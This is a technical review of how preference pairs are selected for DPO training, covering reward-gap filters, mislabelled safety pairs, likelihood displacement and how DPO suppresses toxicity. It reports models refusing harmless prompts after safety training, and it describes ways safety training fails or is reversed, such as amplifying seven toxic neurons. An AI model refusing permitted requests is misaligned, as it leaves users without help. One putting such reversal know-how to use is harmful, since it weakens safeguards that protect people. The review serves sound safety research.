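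Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with one billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two cheaper measures, one of which is the implicit gap of the model in training after a short warm-up. They kept pairs that fell in the middle range on both, which left 52% to 64% of the data. They compared this with filters based on GPT-4 ratings or an external reward model and with random subsets of the same size. These are the length-controlled win rates against the starting model on UltraFeedback's test prompts:

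| Trained model | Full dataset | Random subset | Reward model filter | Middle-range selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.61% | 74.83% | 82.68% | 83.97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.41% | 61.47% | 64.19% | 67.32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.53% | 68.27% | 75.73% | 79.62% |

The reward model filter is the most relevant to a safety pipeline because it uses an external scorer and keeps most of the data (64% for these three models). Training on the data it kept beat training on the full dataset by 2.8 to 5.2 points and training on a random subset by 2.7 to 7.9 points. The GPT-4 filter was less reliable. On Vicuna-Bench, a smaller benchmark, it gave Qwen3-8B a win rate of 52.2%, compared with 58.9% for the random subset and 62.1% for the full dataset.

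Zhang and colleagues also trained models on only the pairs that their middle-range selection had dropped. This still improved both models, with Llama-3.1-8B winning 64.3% of comparisons with its starting model and Qwen3-8B winning 54.8%. But adding the dropped pairs to the selected ones lowered performance. Llama's win rate was 84.0% with the selected pairs alone and 77.6% with the full dataset, and Qwen's was 67.3% and 61.4%.

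They conclude that a pair's quality depends on the model as well as the data, because selections overlap more between models of the same family than between models of different families. But selections can transfer between families. When the small-gap study replaced its Llama-3 selector with one from Gemma 2 or Tülu 3, the resulting reward models had overall accuracies of 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% for the original selector and 71.9% for random pairs. The results are compatible if models share many of their useful pairs and differ on the rest.

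### What a random subset of the same size reveals

Training on a selected subset instead of the full dataset removes particular pairs, but it also reduces the number of updates if the developer keeps the number of passes through the data fixed. DPO can overfit, so fewer updates may help regardless of which pairs remain.

In the Skywork results, training on the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.56%, compared with 18.13% for the full dataset. Training on a random 10% of the data gave 19.60%, so about 60% of the 2.43-point gain came from using a smaller dataset, and only 0.96 points came from choosing pairs by their gaps.

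Training on less data can help or hurt. In the first table of *Less is More*, a random subset beat the full dataset by 9.8 points on TL;DR but lost to it by 7.8 points on HH-RLHF. Without the random subset for comparison, a developer would overestimate the benefit of large external gaps on TL;DR and attribute the entire shortfall on HH-RLHF to them.

Missing controls weaken some of the other evidence. Pang and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback by CHES, the likelihood-displacement score. Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% when trained on all the pairs, 8.1% when the filter kept 90% of them, and 6.2% when it kept 50%. The filter may have removed useful pairs, or the model may have needed more data. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would have distinguished these two explanations.

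The table below summarises the main comparisons. "Matched" means that the experiment included a random subset of the same size.

| Study | Trained models | Definition of gap | Subset | Control | Best-performing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Rating | 5,000 pairs | Equal-sized groups | Large gaps |
| *Less is More* | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B | Reward model and implicit | 2,000 or 6,000 pairs | Matched | Both gaps large |
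| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Reward among 200 responses | One pair per prompt | Same prompts | Wide gap without the lowest-scoring response |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Tülu 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B | Implicit, from another model | 10% | Matched | Small or negative gaps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Pythia | Implicit, from the trained model, plus a validation measure | 52% to 64% | Matched | Middle range |

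### Label reliability and what the model still has to learn

The two gaps may measure different things, which would resolve much of the conflict. A large external gap suggests that the label is reliable, while a large implicit gap in the model being trained means that the model already prefers the chosen response and has little left to learn from the pair.

The DPO gradient combines both. Take a group of pairs with flip rate $e$, and suppose the model gives the truly better responses an implicit reward gap of $u$. With $\sigma$ again the logistic function, the derivative worked out earlier gives an average push towards the better response of

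$$\beta\,\big(1-e-\sigma(u)\big).$$

A wider external gap lowers $e$ and increases the push. A wider implicit gap raises $\sigma(u)$ and reduces it. The table uses the flip rates from the earlier example with random classifier errors, 1.7% for a score gap of 0.30 and 36% for a gap of 0.05:

| | Not yet learned ($u=0$) | Already learned ($u=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable label ($e=1.7\%$) | $0.48\beta$ | $0.03\beta$ |
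| Doubtful label ($e=36\%$) | $0.14\beta$ | $-0.31\beta$ |

Pairs with reliable labels that the model hasn't yet learned do by far the most to strengthen its preference for the better response. Pairs with doubtful labels help a little at first but later weaken that preference. A margin filter selects for reliable labels without accounting for what the model has learned, so it may keep many pairs the model has already learned.

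Huang and colleagues base a selection score on this reasoning, favouring pairs whose external gap is large compared with the model's current implicit gap. When Zhang and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 80.0% and Qwen3-8B reached 67.8%. Both win rates are higher than with the full dataset, and the Qwen result is slightly higher than with Zhang and colleagues' own method.

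This account doesn't explain why *Less is More* gets good results from large implicit gaps. It probably does so because its gaps come from a separate model already trained on part of the same dataset. If that model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, the label contradicts the pattern in the other labels and may well be wrong. The implicit gap from such a model is therefore partly another measure of reliability.

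When the selector and the label disagree, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the selector's errors are independent of the label errors. If the selector orders 70% of pairs correctly, the label is right in 79% of disagreements, and the pair is probably useful for training. If the selector orders 95% correctly, the label is right in only 32% of disagreements.

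The results don't fit this calculation, which implies that negative gaps should be less useful when they come from a better selector. They did the most damage in *Less is More*, whose selector was a 3B model trained on 2,000 pairs, while the small-gap study got its gains with an 8B model that had much more preference training. Subset size may explain part of the mismatch. *Less is More* trained on the most negative 2% to 5% of its data, and the small-gap study also got poor results with the smallest 5% and good results only from 10% upwards. The pairs with the most negative gaps may be mostly mislabelled, with difficult but useful pairs just above them. But *Less is More* also found no benefit from pairs with implicit gaps near zero, so the two sets of results don't fully agree.

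## Experiments that filter safety preference data

Removing safety pairs can make a trained model less harmful, but the clearest gains come from removing pairs with badly wrong labels rather than pairs with close scores. None of the experiments below varies only the score margin. Two use differences in safety or toxicity scores to find reversed labels. The others select pairs by safe and unsafe verdicts, difficulty, similarity, source or variety.

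### Removing pairs with reversed labels

Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, cleaned PKU-SafeRLHF with MD-Judge, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is safe. They removed the 577 of 26,872 pairs (2.1%) whose chosen response scored more than 0.25 below the rejected one. This is in effect a margin filter with a margin of −0.25, so it checks for reversed labels and keeps near-ties.

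They trained a copy of Alpaca-7B with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety. Cleaning the safety data clearly increased the share of safe responses to adult-content prompts, the category in which earlier safety-trained models had done worst. Because they had used MD-Judge both to select the pairs to remove and to score the responses, they also scored the responses with a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, and found the same improvement. They trained on both datasets for the same number of steps, so fewer updates on the cleaned data can't explain the result.

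However, cleaning the data did not improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Tran and colleagues trained models at many settings and plotted safety against helpfulness, and the results with and without cleaning mostly fell on the same curve. Lowering the penalty for drifting from the reference model also moved the results along this curve, making the model safer but less helpful.

The theory of flipped labels may explain why the two changes have similar effects. At DPO's optimum, the change in the log-odds of two responses is the best-fitting implicit reward gap divided by $\beta$. If cleaning reduces the flip rate from 4% to 2%, the best-fitting gap rises from 3.2 to 3.9. Reducing $\beta$ by 18% without cleaning would have the same effect on the log-odds. In this simple model, cleaning makes the safety training stronger without making it more discriminating.

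Tran and colleagues found that safety training had made refusal words such as "sorry" more likely even after prompts of random words. They removed nearly 2,000 pairs with responses that began with such words, but the bias remained. Measuring the bias on random prompts and subtracting it while the model generated text worked better. For one model, this raised the helpfulness win rate against the starting model from 0.59 to 0.67 while safety stayed high.

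### Removing pairs compared with swapping their labels

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from AllenAI, to its preference data. The model refused harmful requests almost every time before DPO, but afterwards it sometimes complied if the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Across 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts, 7.6% were harmful.

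The DPO dataset has 378,341 pairs on general topics. Twenty language models wrote the responses and GPT-4o graded them. The top-graded response to each prompt became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. Some pairs therefore reward a model for carrying out a harmful request and penalise a refusal.

To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model and averaged its activations (internal numerical states) over each response. For each prompt, they subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful response's average to get a direction, then averaged the 150 directions to get a probe. They calculated the same kind of difference for each training pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely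 their differences matched the probe.

They compared this ranking with three others. In one, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses, and the pairs whose chosen response was more toxic by the widest margin came first. This amounts to sorting by score gap with the most negative gaps at the top. Another ranking used gradients, the weight changes that each pair would cause, and the last was random. For each ranking, they removed the top pairs or swapped their labels, then repeated the DPO training. The harmful-response rates were:

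| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Toxicity difference | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Activation probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe (8% of the data) cut the harmful rate by 62%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs made little difference, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the 62% drop.

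The toxicity ranking is the closest of the four to a margin filter. Removing its top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, more than halved the harmful rate, but removing another 27,000 did not lower it further. Xiao and Aranguri don't report the toxicity differences within pairs, but the differences are probably smaller in those later pairs, and many may be near-ties. If many are, the result suggests that removing near-ties from this dataset did little to reduce this behaviour.

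Swapping labels did better than removing pairs because a reversed pair still contains useful information. Once the labels are corrected, a pair containing a harmful answer and a refusal clearly teaches the model to prefer the refusal. If a group of pairs has a flip rate $e$ of 90%, its net push towards the better responses, $1-2e$, is −0.8. Removing the group changes the push to 0, and swapping the labels changes it to +0.8.

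Borderline pairs are different because most of their labels are probably right. In the earlier example with random classifier errors, pairs with a score gap of 0.05 gave a push of +0.28, so removing them would lose a weak but useful signal, and swapping their labels would do harm. The success of swapping shows that discarding pairs can waste information, but it doesn't support swapping the labels of borderline pairs.

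Part of the 78% reduction also doesn't come from finding bad labels. Swapping 30,000 random labels cut the harmful rate to 5.0%, possibly because random flips weaken everything the model learns from DPO, including this behaviour. Swapping the labels selected by the probe gave a rate 67% lower than that control. The equivalent figure for removal is 57%, so swapping has a smaller advantage over removal than in the headline figures.

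Swapping labels also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to 68.2% when the probe chose the 30,000 pairs and to 68.5% when they were random. Refusals of harmless prompts on the XSTest benchmark rose from 6.8% to 11.2% and 10.8% respectively, though the standard errors are about 2 points. Random swaps had similar effects, so the harm seems to come from changing so many labels. Removing pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following.

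The results for small numbers of swaps are harder to explain. Swapping the top 3,000 labels did worse than removing those pairs with all three informed rankings, but it should have helped at least as much if most of those labels were reversed. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise. The reported intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

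Not every top-ranked pair is a clear mistake. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study from Goodfire, the AI company where Aranguri works, describes the five pairs at each end of the ranking. In one of the top five, a poem that mocks a public figure's looks is preferred to a refusal. The bottom five teach the model to refuse, and in one of them a refusal is preferred to a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Swapping the responses in the first pair or keeping the second pair could make the model too cautious.

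Xiao and Aranguri also filtered pairs by the model that generated the responses. They looked for models whose chosen responses appeared unusually often among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed all the pairs from the worst four of the twenty models. With the best version of the ranking, the harmful rate fell to 1.2%, lower than with any removal or swapping of individual pairs, and GSM8K accuracy did not fall.

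### Training only on safe-against-unsafe pairs

Rules that require a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one remove more data than a label check, because they also discard some correctly ordered pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested removing pairs with two unsafe responses and pairs with two safe ones. Training on the remaining data gave a much higher safety rate, but dropping the pairs with two safe responses greatly reduced helpfulness. The model may learn nothing about avoiding harm from those pairs, but it does learn which of two acceptable answers is more useful.

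Margin filters have this drawback too. Two safe responses usually have nearly equal harm scores, so the filter removes the pair even if one answer is far more helpful. A pipeline that uses the same data for safety and helpfulness therefore loses much of its helpfulness training, while one with separate helpfulness data loses less.

Kumar and colleagues trained all their models on strict safe-against-unsafe pairs, so their experiments don't measure the effect of that filter. They tested whether the order of easy and hard pairs matters, using versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with the built-in refusals removed so that the models had to learn safety from the pairs.

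Their measure of difficulty compares the model's own answer with the two responses in the pair. Before training, the model answers each prompt, and a separate encoder turns all three texts into vectors. The difficulty margin is

$$m=\cos(\text{own answer},\text{safe response})-\cos(\text{own answer},\text{unsafe response}),$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A pair is easy if the model's answer already resembles the safe response and hard if it resembles the unsafe one. The harm scores play no part, and two nearly identical responses give a margin near zero, which places the pair between these extremes.

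Kumar and colleagues compared five training methods. The harmful-response rates below are averages over the three models and three benchmarks of harmful requests:

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a pool that gradually admits harder pairs | Fixed | 13.9% |
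| Curri-DPO | Three stages from easy to hard, random within each | Updated between stages | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages from easy to hard, with a growing pool in each | Updated between stages | 9.9% |

Sqrt-Competence is more than a change of order, because it shows the model some pairs more often than others. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. After a fraction $s$ of training, the pool contains the pairs with $d$ up to about $\sqrt s$. A pair joins the pool when $s=d^2$, and its chance of selection falls as the pool grows. Compared with ordinary shuffling, its expected number of appearances is multiplied by

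$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt s}=2(1-d).$$

The easiest pairs thus appear twice as often as usual, while the hardest tenth of the data supplies only 1% of the training examples. Sqrt-Competence therefore works partly as a soft filter against hard pairs. It beat standard DPO by nearly 10 points.

Staged-Competence did better still, although it trains as much on the hardest third of the pairs as on the easiest third. The comparison suggests that hard pairs are useful once the model has learned the easy ones, but the update to the reference model could also explain the difference. None of the five methods trains on easy pairs or hard pairs alone, so we can't tell from this study whether discarding the hard ones would help.

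To measure the effect of losing good pairs, Kumar and colleagues randomly removed a quarter or half of the pairs from each difficulty level and trained with Staged-Competence on the rest. For Llama-3, the average harmful rate hardly changed, at 11.4% with all the data, 10.3% with three quarters and 12.3% with half. For Qwen3, it rose from 4.0% to 16.1% and then 46.0%. These are single runs, and the full training set had only about 8,700 pairs, but they show that a filter can greatly raise the harmful rate just by leaving too little data.

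With four times as many pairs from BeaverTails, Staged-Competence trained on half the data did better than standard DPO trained on all of it, for both Qwen3 and Llama-3. A filter that removes half the pairs is therefore probably less risky when the original dataset is large.

### Likelihood displacement

Borderline pairs could also do harm when their labels are correct, through likelihood displacement. In this process, the chosen response becomes less probable during training, and the probability it loses may shift to a third response that is worse than both responses in the pair.

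To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a model can answer a request with "No" (70% probability), "Never" (20%) or "Yes" (10%). On a scale from refusal to agreement, "Never" is at −1.5, "No" is at −1 and "Yes" is at +1. The model's internal state is a number $h$, and each word's log-score is its position on the scale times $h$, plus a constant.

Now train the model to prefer "No" to "Never":

1. The update moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen position minus the rejected one. Here that is $-1-(-1.5)=+0.5$, towards agreement, because "No" is a milder refusal than "Never".
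2. Suppose $h$ rises by 1 in total. The log-score of "Never" falls by 1.5, the log-score of "No" falls by 1 and the log-score of "Yes" rises by 1.
3. The new probabilities are about 45% for "No", 8% for "Never" and 47% for "Yes".

The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 3.5 to 5.8, so the DPO loss has fallen as intended. But "Yes" is now the most likely answer, because the two refusals have so much in common that the difference between their vectors points away from refusing. In a real model, training also changes the word vectors, which can partly offset this effect.

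*Unintentional Unalignment* reports the same pattern in language models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and words including "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten prompts. Displacement can also be harmless, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes".

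For longer responses, the paper measures similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model produces a vector, or hidden embedding, before each token of a response. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large if they are long and point the same way. It roughly measures how much training that pushes the rejected response down also lowers the chosen response's probability, while the second term measures how much training that pushes the chosen response up raises that probability. When the score is high, the first effect is strong compared with the second, so the chosen response is likely to lose probability.

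In the safety experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

A pipeline can easily produce pairs of similar refusals by accident. If it samples two responses per prompt from a model that refuses 74.4% of the time, at least 55% of the pairs will be two refusals. A ranking model may still prefer one of them for its wording. A margin filter would usually drop these pairs because both responses have low harm scores. Displacement is therefore a separate reason to filter near-ties.

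*Unintentional Unalignment* filtered pairs by the similarity of their two responses instead of by score margin. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals, and it worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to keep the chosen response probable. Other similarity measures, based on hidden embeddings or shared words, were less accurate at identifying the pairs that harm training. The benefit may not extend to general training, since Pang and colleagues got lower win rates after filtering UltraFeedback by CHES.

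### Why the score gap can miss similarity

The score gap and CHES can disagree in either direction, because CHES depends on the internal state of the model in training. The table gives four invented pairs, two of which appeared in the first section, with informal guesses about similarity, since the actual CHES scores would depend on the model:

| Pair | Score gap | Similarity | Margin filter | Similarity filter |
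|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two polite refusals with slightly different wording | Near 0 | High | drop | drop |
| "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and "Always mix bleach with ammonia" | Large, from a safety judge | High | keep | probably drop |
| Fair advice to a landlord and courteous prejudice | 0.17 | Lower | drop | probably keep |
| Calm advice about a neighbour and obscene abuse | 0.83 | Low | keep | probably keep |

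The two responses in the bleach pair share almost all their words but have opposite meanings, so training against the dangerous one could also make the safe one less likely. Conversely, the margin filter drops the landlord pair, even though its responses differ enough that this displacement is less of a concern.

Response length can also give a pair with a wide score gap a high CHES score, because the formula sums the embeddings of all the tokens. Suppose the chosen response is a 10-token refusal, the rejected one is a 100-token harmful answer, and their average embeddings each have norm 1 and an inner product of 0.3. The CHES score is then $10\times100\times0.3-10^2=200$, while two identical refusals would score 0. By this measure, the first pair could pose a greater risk of displacement than the identical refusals.

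### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A model can also learn the wrong thing from pairs whose responses are very different. *More is Less* (2025), which is unrelated to *Less is More*, compares ways of producing safety pairs. Models trained only on their own responses were better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) than models whose pairs included responses from people or other models. Using a stronger model's answers as the chosen responses was especially harmful to safety. All the methods led to about the same performance on general tasks.

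When the pairs combined outside responses with the model's own, the training loss fell quickly but safety was poor. *More is Less* suggests that the model learned superficial differences between the sources. For example, if every chosen response comes from one source, the model can reduce the loss by imitating that source's opening phrases or formatting, without learning what makes a response harmful.

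Such a shortcut is hard to correct because DPO gives a pair less weight as its implicit reward gap grows. If differences in style alone produce a gap of 4, the pair has less than 4% of its original weight, so further training on it teaches the model little about the harm itself.

This comparison tests the effect of the responses' source, not of a margin filter. A margin filter can't detect the problem because the score gap reflects how harmful the responses are, not whether their style reveals which one is preferred. It may worsen the problem by keeping the pairs with the greatest contrast. The risk is probably smaller in pipelines like Arif and colleagues', where both responses come from versions of the same model.

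A model can learn refusal as a shortcut and refuse safe prompts as well as unsafe ones. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) trained a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 to avoid toxic responses in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. For unsafe prompts, the chosen responses were refusals written by GPT-4o, and the rejected ones were the model's original toxic replies. DPO reduced the share of toxic responses to unsafe prompts from 50.5% to 7.4% but increased refusals of safe prompts from 0.2% to 69.4%.

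Lim and colleagues explain that refusing always lowers the loss on these pairs. The data contained no safe prompts that would penalise a model for refusing everything. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO reduced the false refusal rate to 24.0%, which was still far above the starting rate.

They also tested KTO, a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. After the same supervised fine-tuning, KTO on unsafe prompts alone led to a false refusal rate of 30.6%. Adding safe prompts with ordinary helpful answers reduced this to 1.0%, with 8.7% of responses to unsafe prompts being toxic. The false refusals were therefore probably due mainly to the lack of safe prompts, and a higher margin would not have added any.

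Strict pairs don't always cause over-refusal. With standard DPO, Kumar and colleagues' models refused between 0% and 1.6% of harmless prompts on XSTest. The chosen responses in their training pairs only had to be safe, so some may have answered the request instead of refusing. Their models also started without their built-in refusals. Lim and colleagues used a different test, with safe prompts taken from the same online communities as the unsafe ones.

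### Selecting pairs for variety

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs by how much each one added to those already chosen, without using a harm score or a margin. It kept 30,000 (11.6%) of the 259,000 pairs in five combined safety datasets.

It represents each pair by the difference between the language model's average internal vectors for the two responses. The length of this difference, after some processing, gives the pair a strength $q$. A similarity $K$ between 0 and 1 shows how closely two pairs match. For a set of two pairs, the main part of the selection score is the logarithm of

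$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-K^2).$$

If the pairs match exactly, $K=1$ and the product is zero, so the second pair adds nothing. Suppose the method has selected a pair with strength 1 and has two candidates for the next. The first candidate has strength 1 and a similarity of 0.95 to the selected pair, which gives a product of 0.10. The second has strength 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1, which gives 0.25. The method picks the second candidate, even though it is weaker, because it is much less similar to the selected pair. A rule that ranks each pair separately, as a margin filter does, can't account for similarity between pairs.

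Zhang, Nian and colleagues tested the resulting models on four jailbreak benchmarks and two tests of truthfulness and toxicity. They report that training on the selected pairs produced most of the safety gains of the full dataset and preserved general abilities. Much of the data was therefore redundant, at least for these tests, and keeping few pairs need not be a problem if they cover a wide range of cases.

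The method could still miss subtle or unusual harm. A pair gets a low strength if its two responses have similar internal vectors, even if the difference between them matters. To exclude noise, the method also reduces the weight of pairs that are unusual for their dataset. This adjustment applies only to directions that the largest dataset doesn't cover. But a rare kind of harm may lie in one of those directions, and the method may treat its few examples as noise.

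## What filtered training changes inside the model and on unfamiliar prompts

Training on pairs with a clear contrast can greatly reduce how often a model produces toxic text, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. None of the experiments below shows how much of this reduction comes from discarding borderline pairs. They do show that DPO suppresses toxic text without removing the model's ability to write it. Refusal tests suggest that over-refusal depends mainly on whether the training data includes harmless prompts, which a filter based on harm scores tends to remove.

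### Toxic responses after policy patching

Arif and colleagues trained their toxicity patches on pairs that passed the margin filter and the winner threshold. They then tested the patches on a held-out tenth of their RealToxicityPrompts data and on ATTAQ, a separate set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. They sampled 25 responses to each prompt, and the toxic rate is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic response.

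| Model | Test prompts | Toxic rate, original | Toxic rate, patched | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RealToxicityPrompts | 99.2% | 12.5% | 8.67 | 10.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | ATTAQ | 84.2% | 5.8% | 7.21 | 9.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | RealToxicityPrompts | 98.3% | 45.8% | 8.04 | 14.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | ATTAQ | 80.8% | 17.5% | 7.48 | 11.26 |
| Aya-23-8B | RealToxicityPrompts | 96.7% | 12.5% | 9.09 | 12.55 |
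| Aya-23-8B | ATTAQ | 75.0% | 0.0% | 7.34 | 10.81 |

In relative terms, the toxic rate fell further on ATTAQ than on the familiar kind of prompt, but the responses became less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how badly another language model (here Llama-2-7B) predicts them, rose by 25% to 79%. Low toxicity doesn't require this much loss of fluency. The detoxified version of Llama-3 that supplied the chosen responses had a lower toxic rate on RealToxicityPrompts than the patched model (35.8%) and a perplexity of 9.54. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point for the two Llama models but by 5.4 points for Aya.

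The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate experiment on combining patches, Arif and colleagues again used 120 RealToxicityPrompts prompts with 25 responses each, but the toxic rate for Llama-2 with a toxicity patch was 43% rather than 12.5%.

We can't tell from these results whether the margin filter helped, because no model was trained on unfiltered pairs for comparison. Training on the preference pairs clearly helped, since supervised fine-tuning alone left toxicity close to its original level. But an unfiltered set might have worked just as well, especially since a margin of 0.3 was probably lenient for this data. The patch's starting values also had a large effect. Arif and colleagues started it from the embeddings of a written instruction to generate safe responses. When they used random values instead, Llama-2's toxic rate was 66% rather than 18%.

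Perspective API also scored the responses in the pairs and then graded the trained models, so any kind of harm it misses could pass through both stages. This matters most on ATTAQ, where a polite, accurate explanation of how to commit a crime would probably count as non-toxic.

In one of the paper's examples of this problem, a prompt contains a death threat and breaks off at "and I". The detoxified Llama-2 model continues "am going to enjoy it", then attributes the words to a suspect in a missing-person case. Perspective scored this continuation 0.017. The example comes from the test results, but a training response like it would easily pass the winner threshold and score far below almost any openly abusive reply.

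The patched Llama-2 model was also much less toxic by Perspective's measure than the detoxified model it learned from (12.5% against 46.7%). One likely reason is that the patch learned from the lowest-scoring of 25 responses each time, rather than from the detoxified model's typical ones. Some of those responses are harmless, but others may be more toxic than their Perspective scores suggest. A second scorer or human raters could help to separate the two.

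### Training without a minimum gap

Wehner and Fritz set no margin, but DPO still reduced the share of toxic responses from 0.23 to 0.11. They tested one response to each of 100 prompts after a single training run, so the difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. As in the patching experiments, the same toxicity classifier chose the pairs and graded the results.

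At least a quarter of the pairs probably had both responses on the same side of the classifier's boundary, based on the earlier calculation for five responses and a toxic rate of 23%. Many of these pairs would have small score gaps. Including them did not prevent the improvement, but the experiment can't show whether they helped or hindered it.

The final rate of 11% and the 12.5% for the patched Llama-2 measure different things. If every prompt had an 11% chance of producing a toxic response, 95% of prompts would produce at least one in 25 attempts.

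Wehner and Fritz also built pairs with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text. Training on these pairs gave toxic rates of 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with ten, too close to the 0.11 from classifier-scored pairs to show that either kind of scorer works better. The choice of scorer did affect how well new probes could detect toxicity in the trained model's activations. Their accuracy (0.5 is chance) was 0.77 when the model had trained on classifier-scored pairs and 0.93 to 0.99 when it had trained on probe-scored pairs.

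### How DPO suppresses toxic text

Lee and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines when it activates, and a value vector, which it adds to the model's internal state when it does. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then identified the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these made obscenities or insults more likely as the next word.

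DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Small changes spread across earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that the toxic neurons activated less. For one prompt ending in "she's full of", the original model's most likely next word was an obscenity. After DPO, the same word still ranked third, behind "it" and "herself".

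To test whether the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons activate more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, made the main correction to this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They confirmed that DPO makes only small changes to the weights, but found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a minority of its effect. They used activation patching, which sets selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons were responsible for the reduction in toxicity, this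 should reproduce most of it. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction.

The rest came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the model. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxic direction, and the others moved towards it. Setting all the neurons that moved away to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models, and achieved 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction in the other two.

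*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes toxicity as spread across layers. An approach based on an existing method for erasing knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, so the paper uses an objective that covers several layers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO suppresses harmful capabilities only weakly, so a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model could bring them back. Both studies suggest that the changes are small because DPO penalises drifting from the reference model. A margin filter leaves that penalty in place. It may strengthen the suppression by removing contradictory labels, but there is little reason to expect it to remove the capabilities themselves. Neither study tested a filter, and both used the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made by steering GPT-2 towards toxic text.

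The studies also show how narrow "toxicity" can be in these tests. The words most closely associated with the probes are mainly swear words. Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce DPO's effect without any preference pairs or training. They averaged the embeddings of five swear words and subtracted the average for five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". They then adjusted the activations of many neurons by 1%, in whichever direction moved the model's state away from the swear words. The table shows average toxicity scores from the classifier Detoxify when they adjusted 60% of neurons:

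| Model | Original | After DPO | Ten-word edit | Share of DPO's reduction from the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.238 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.258 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.162 | 17% |

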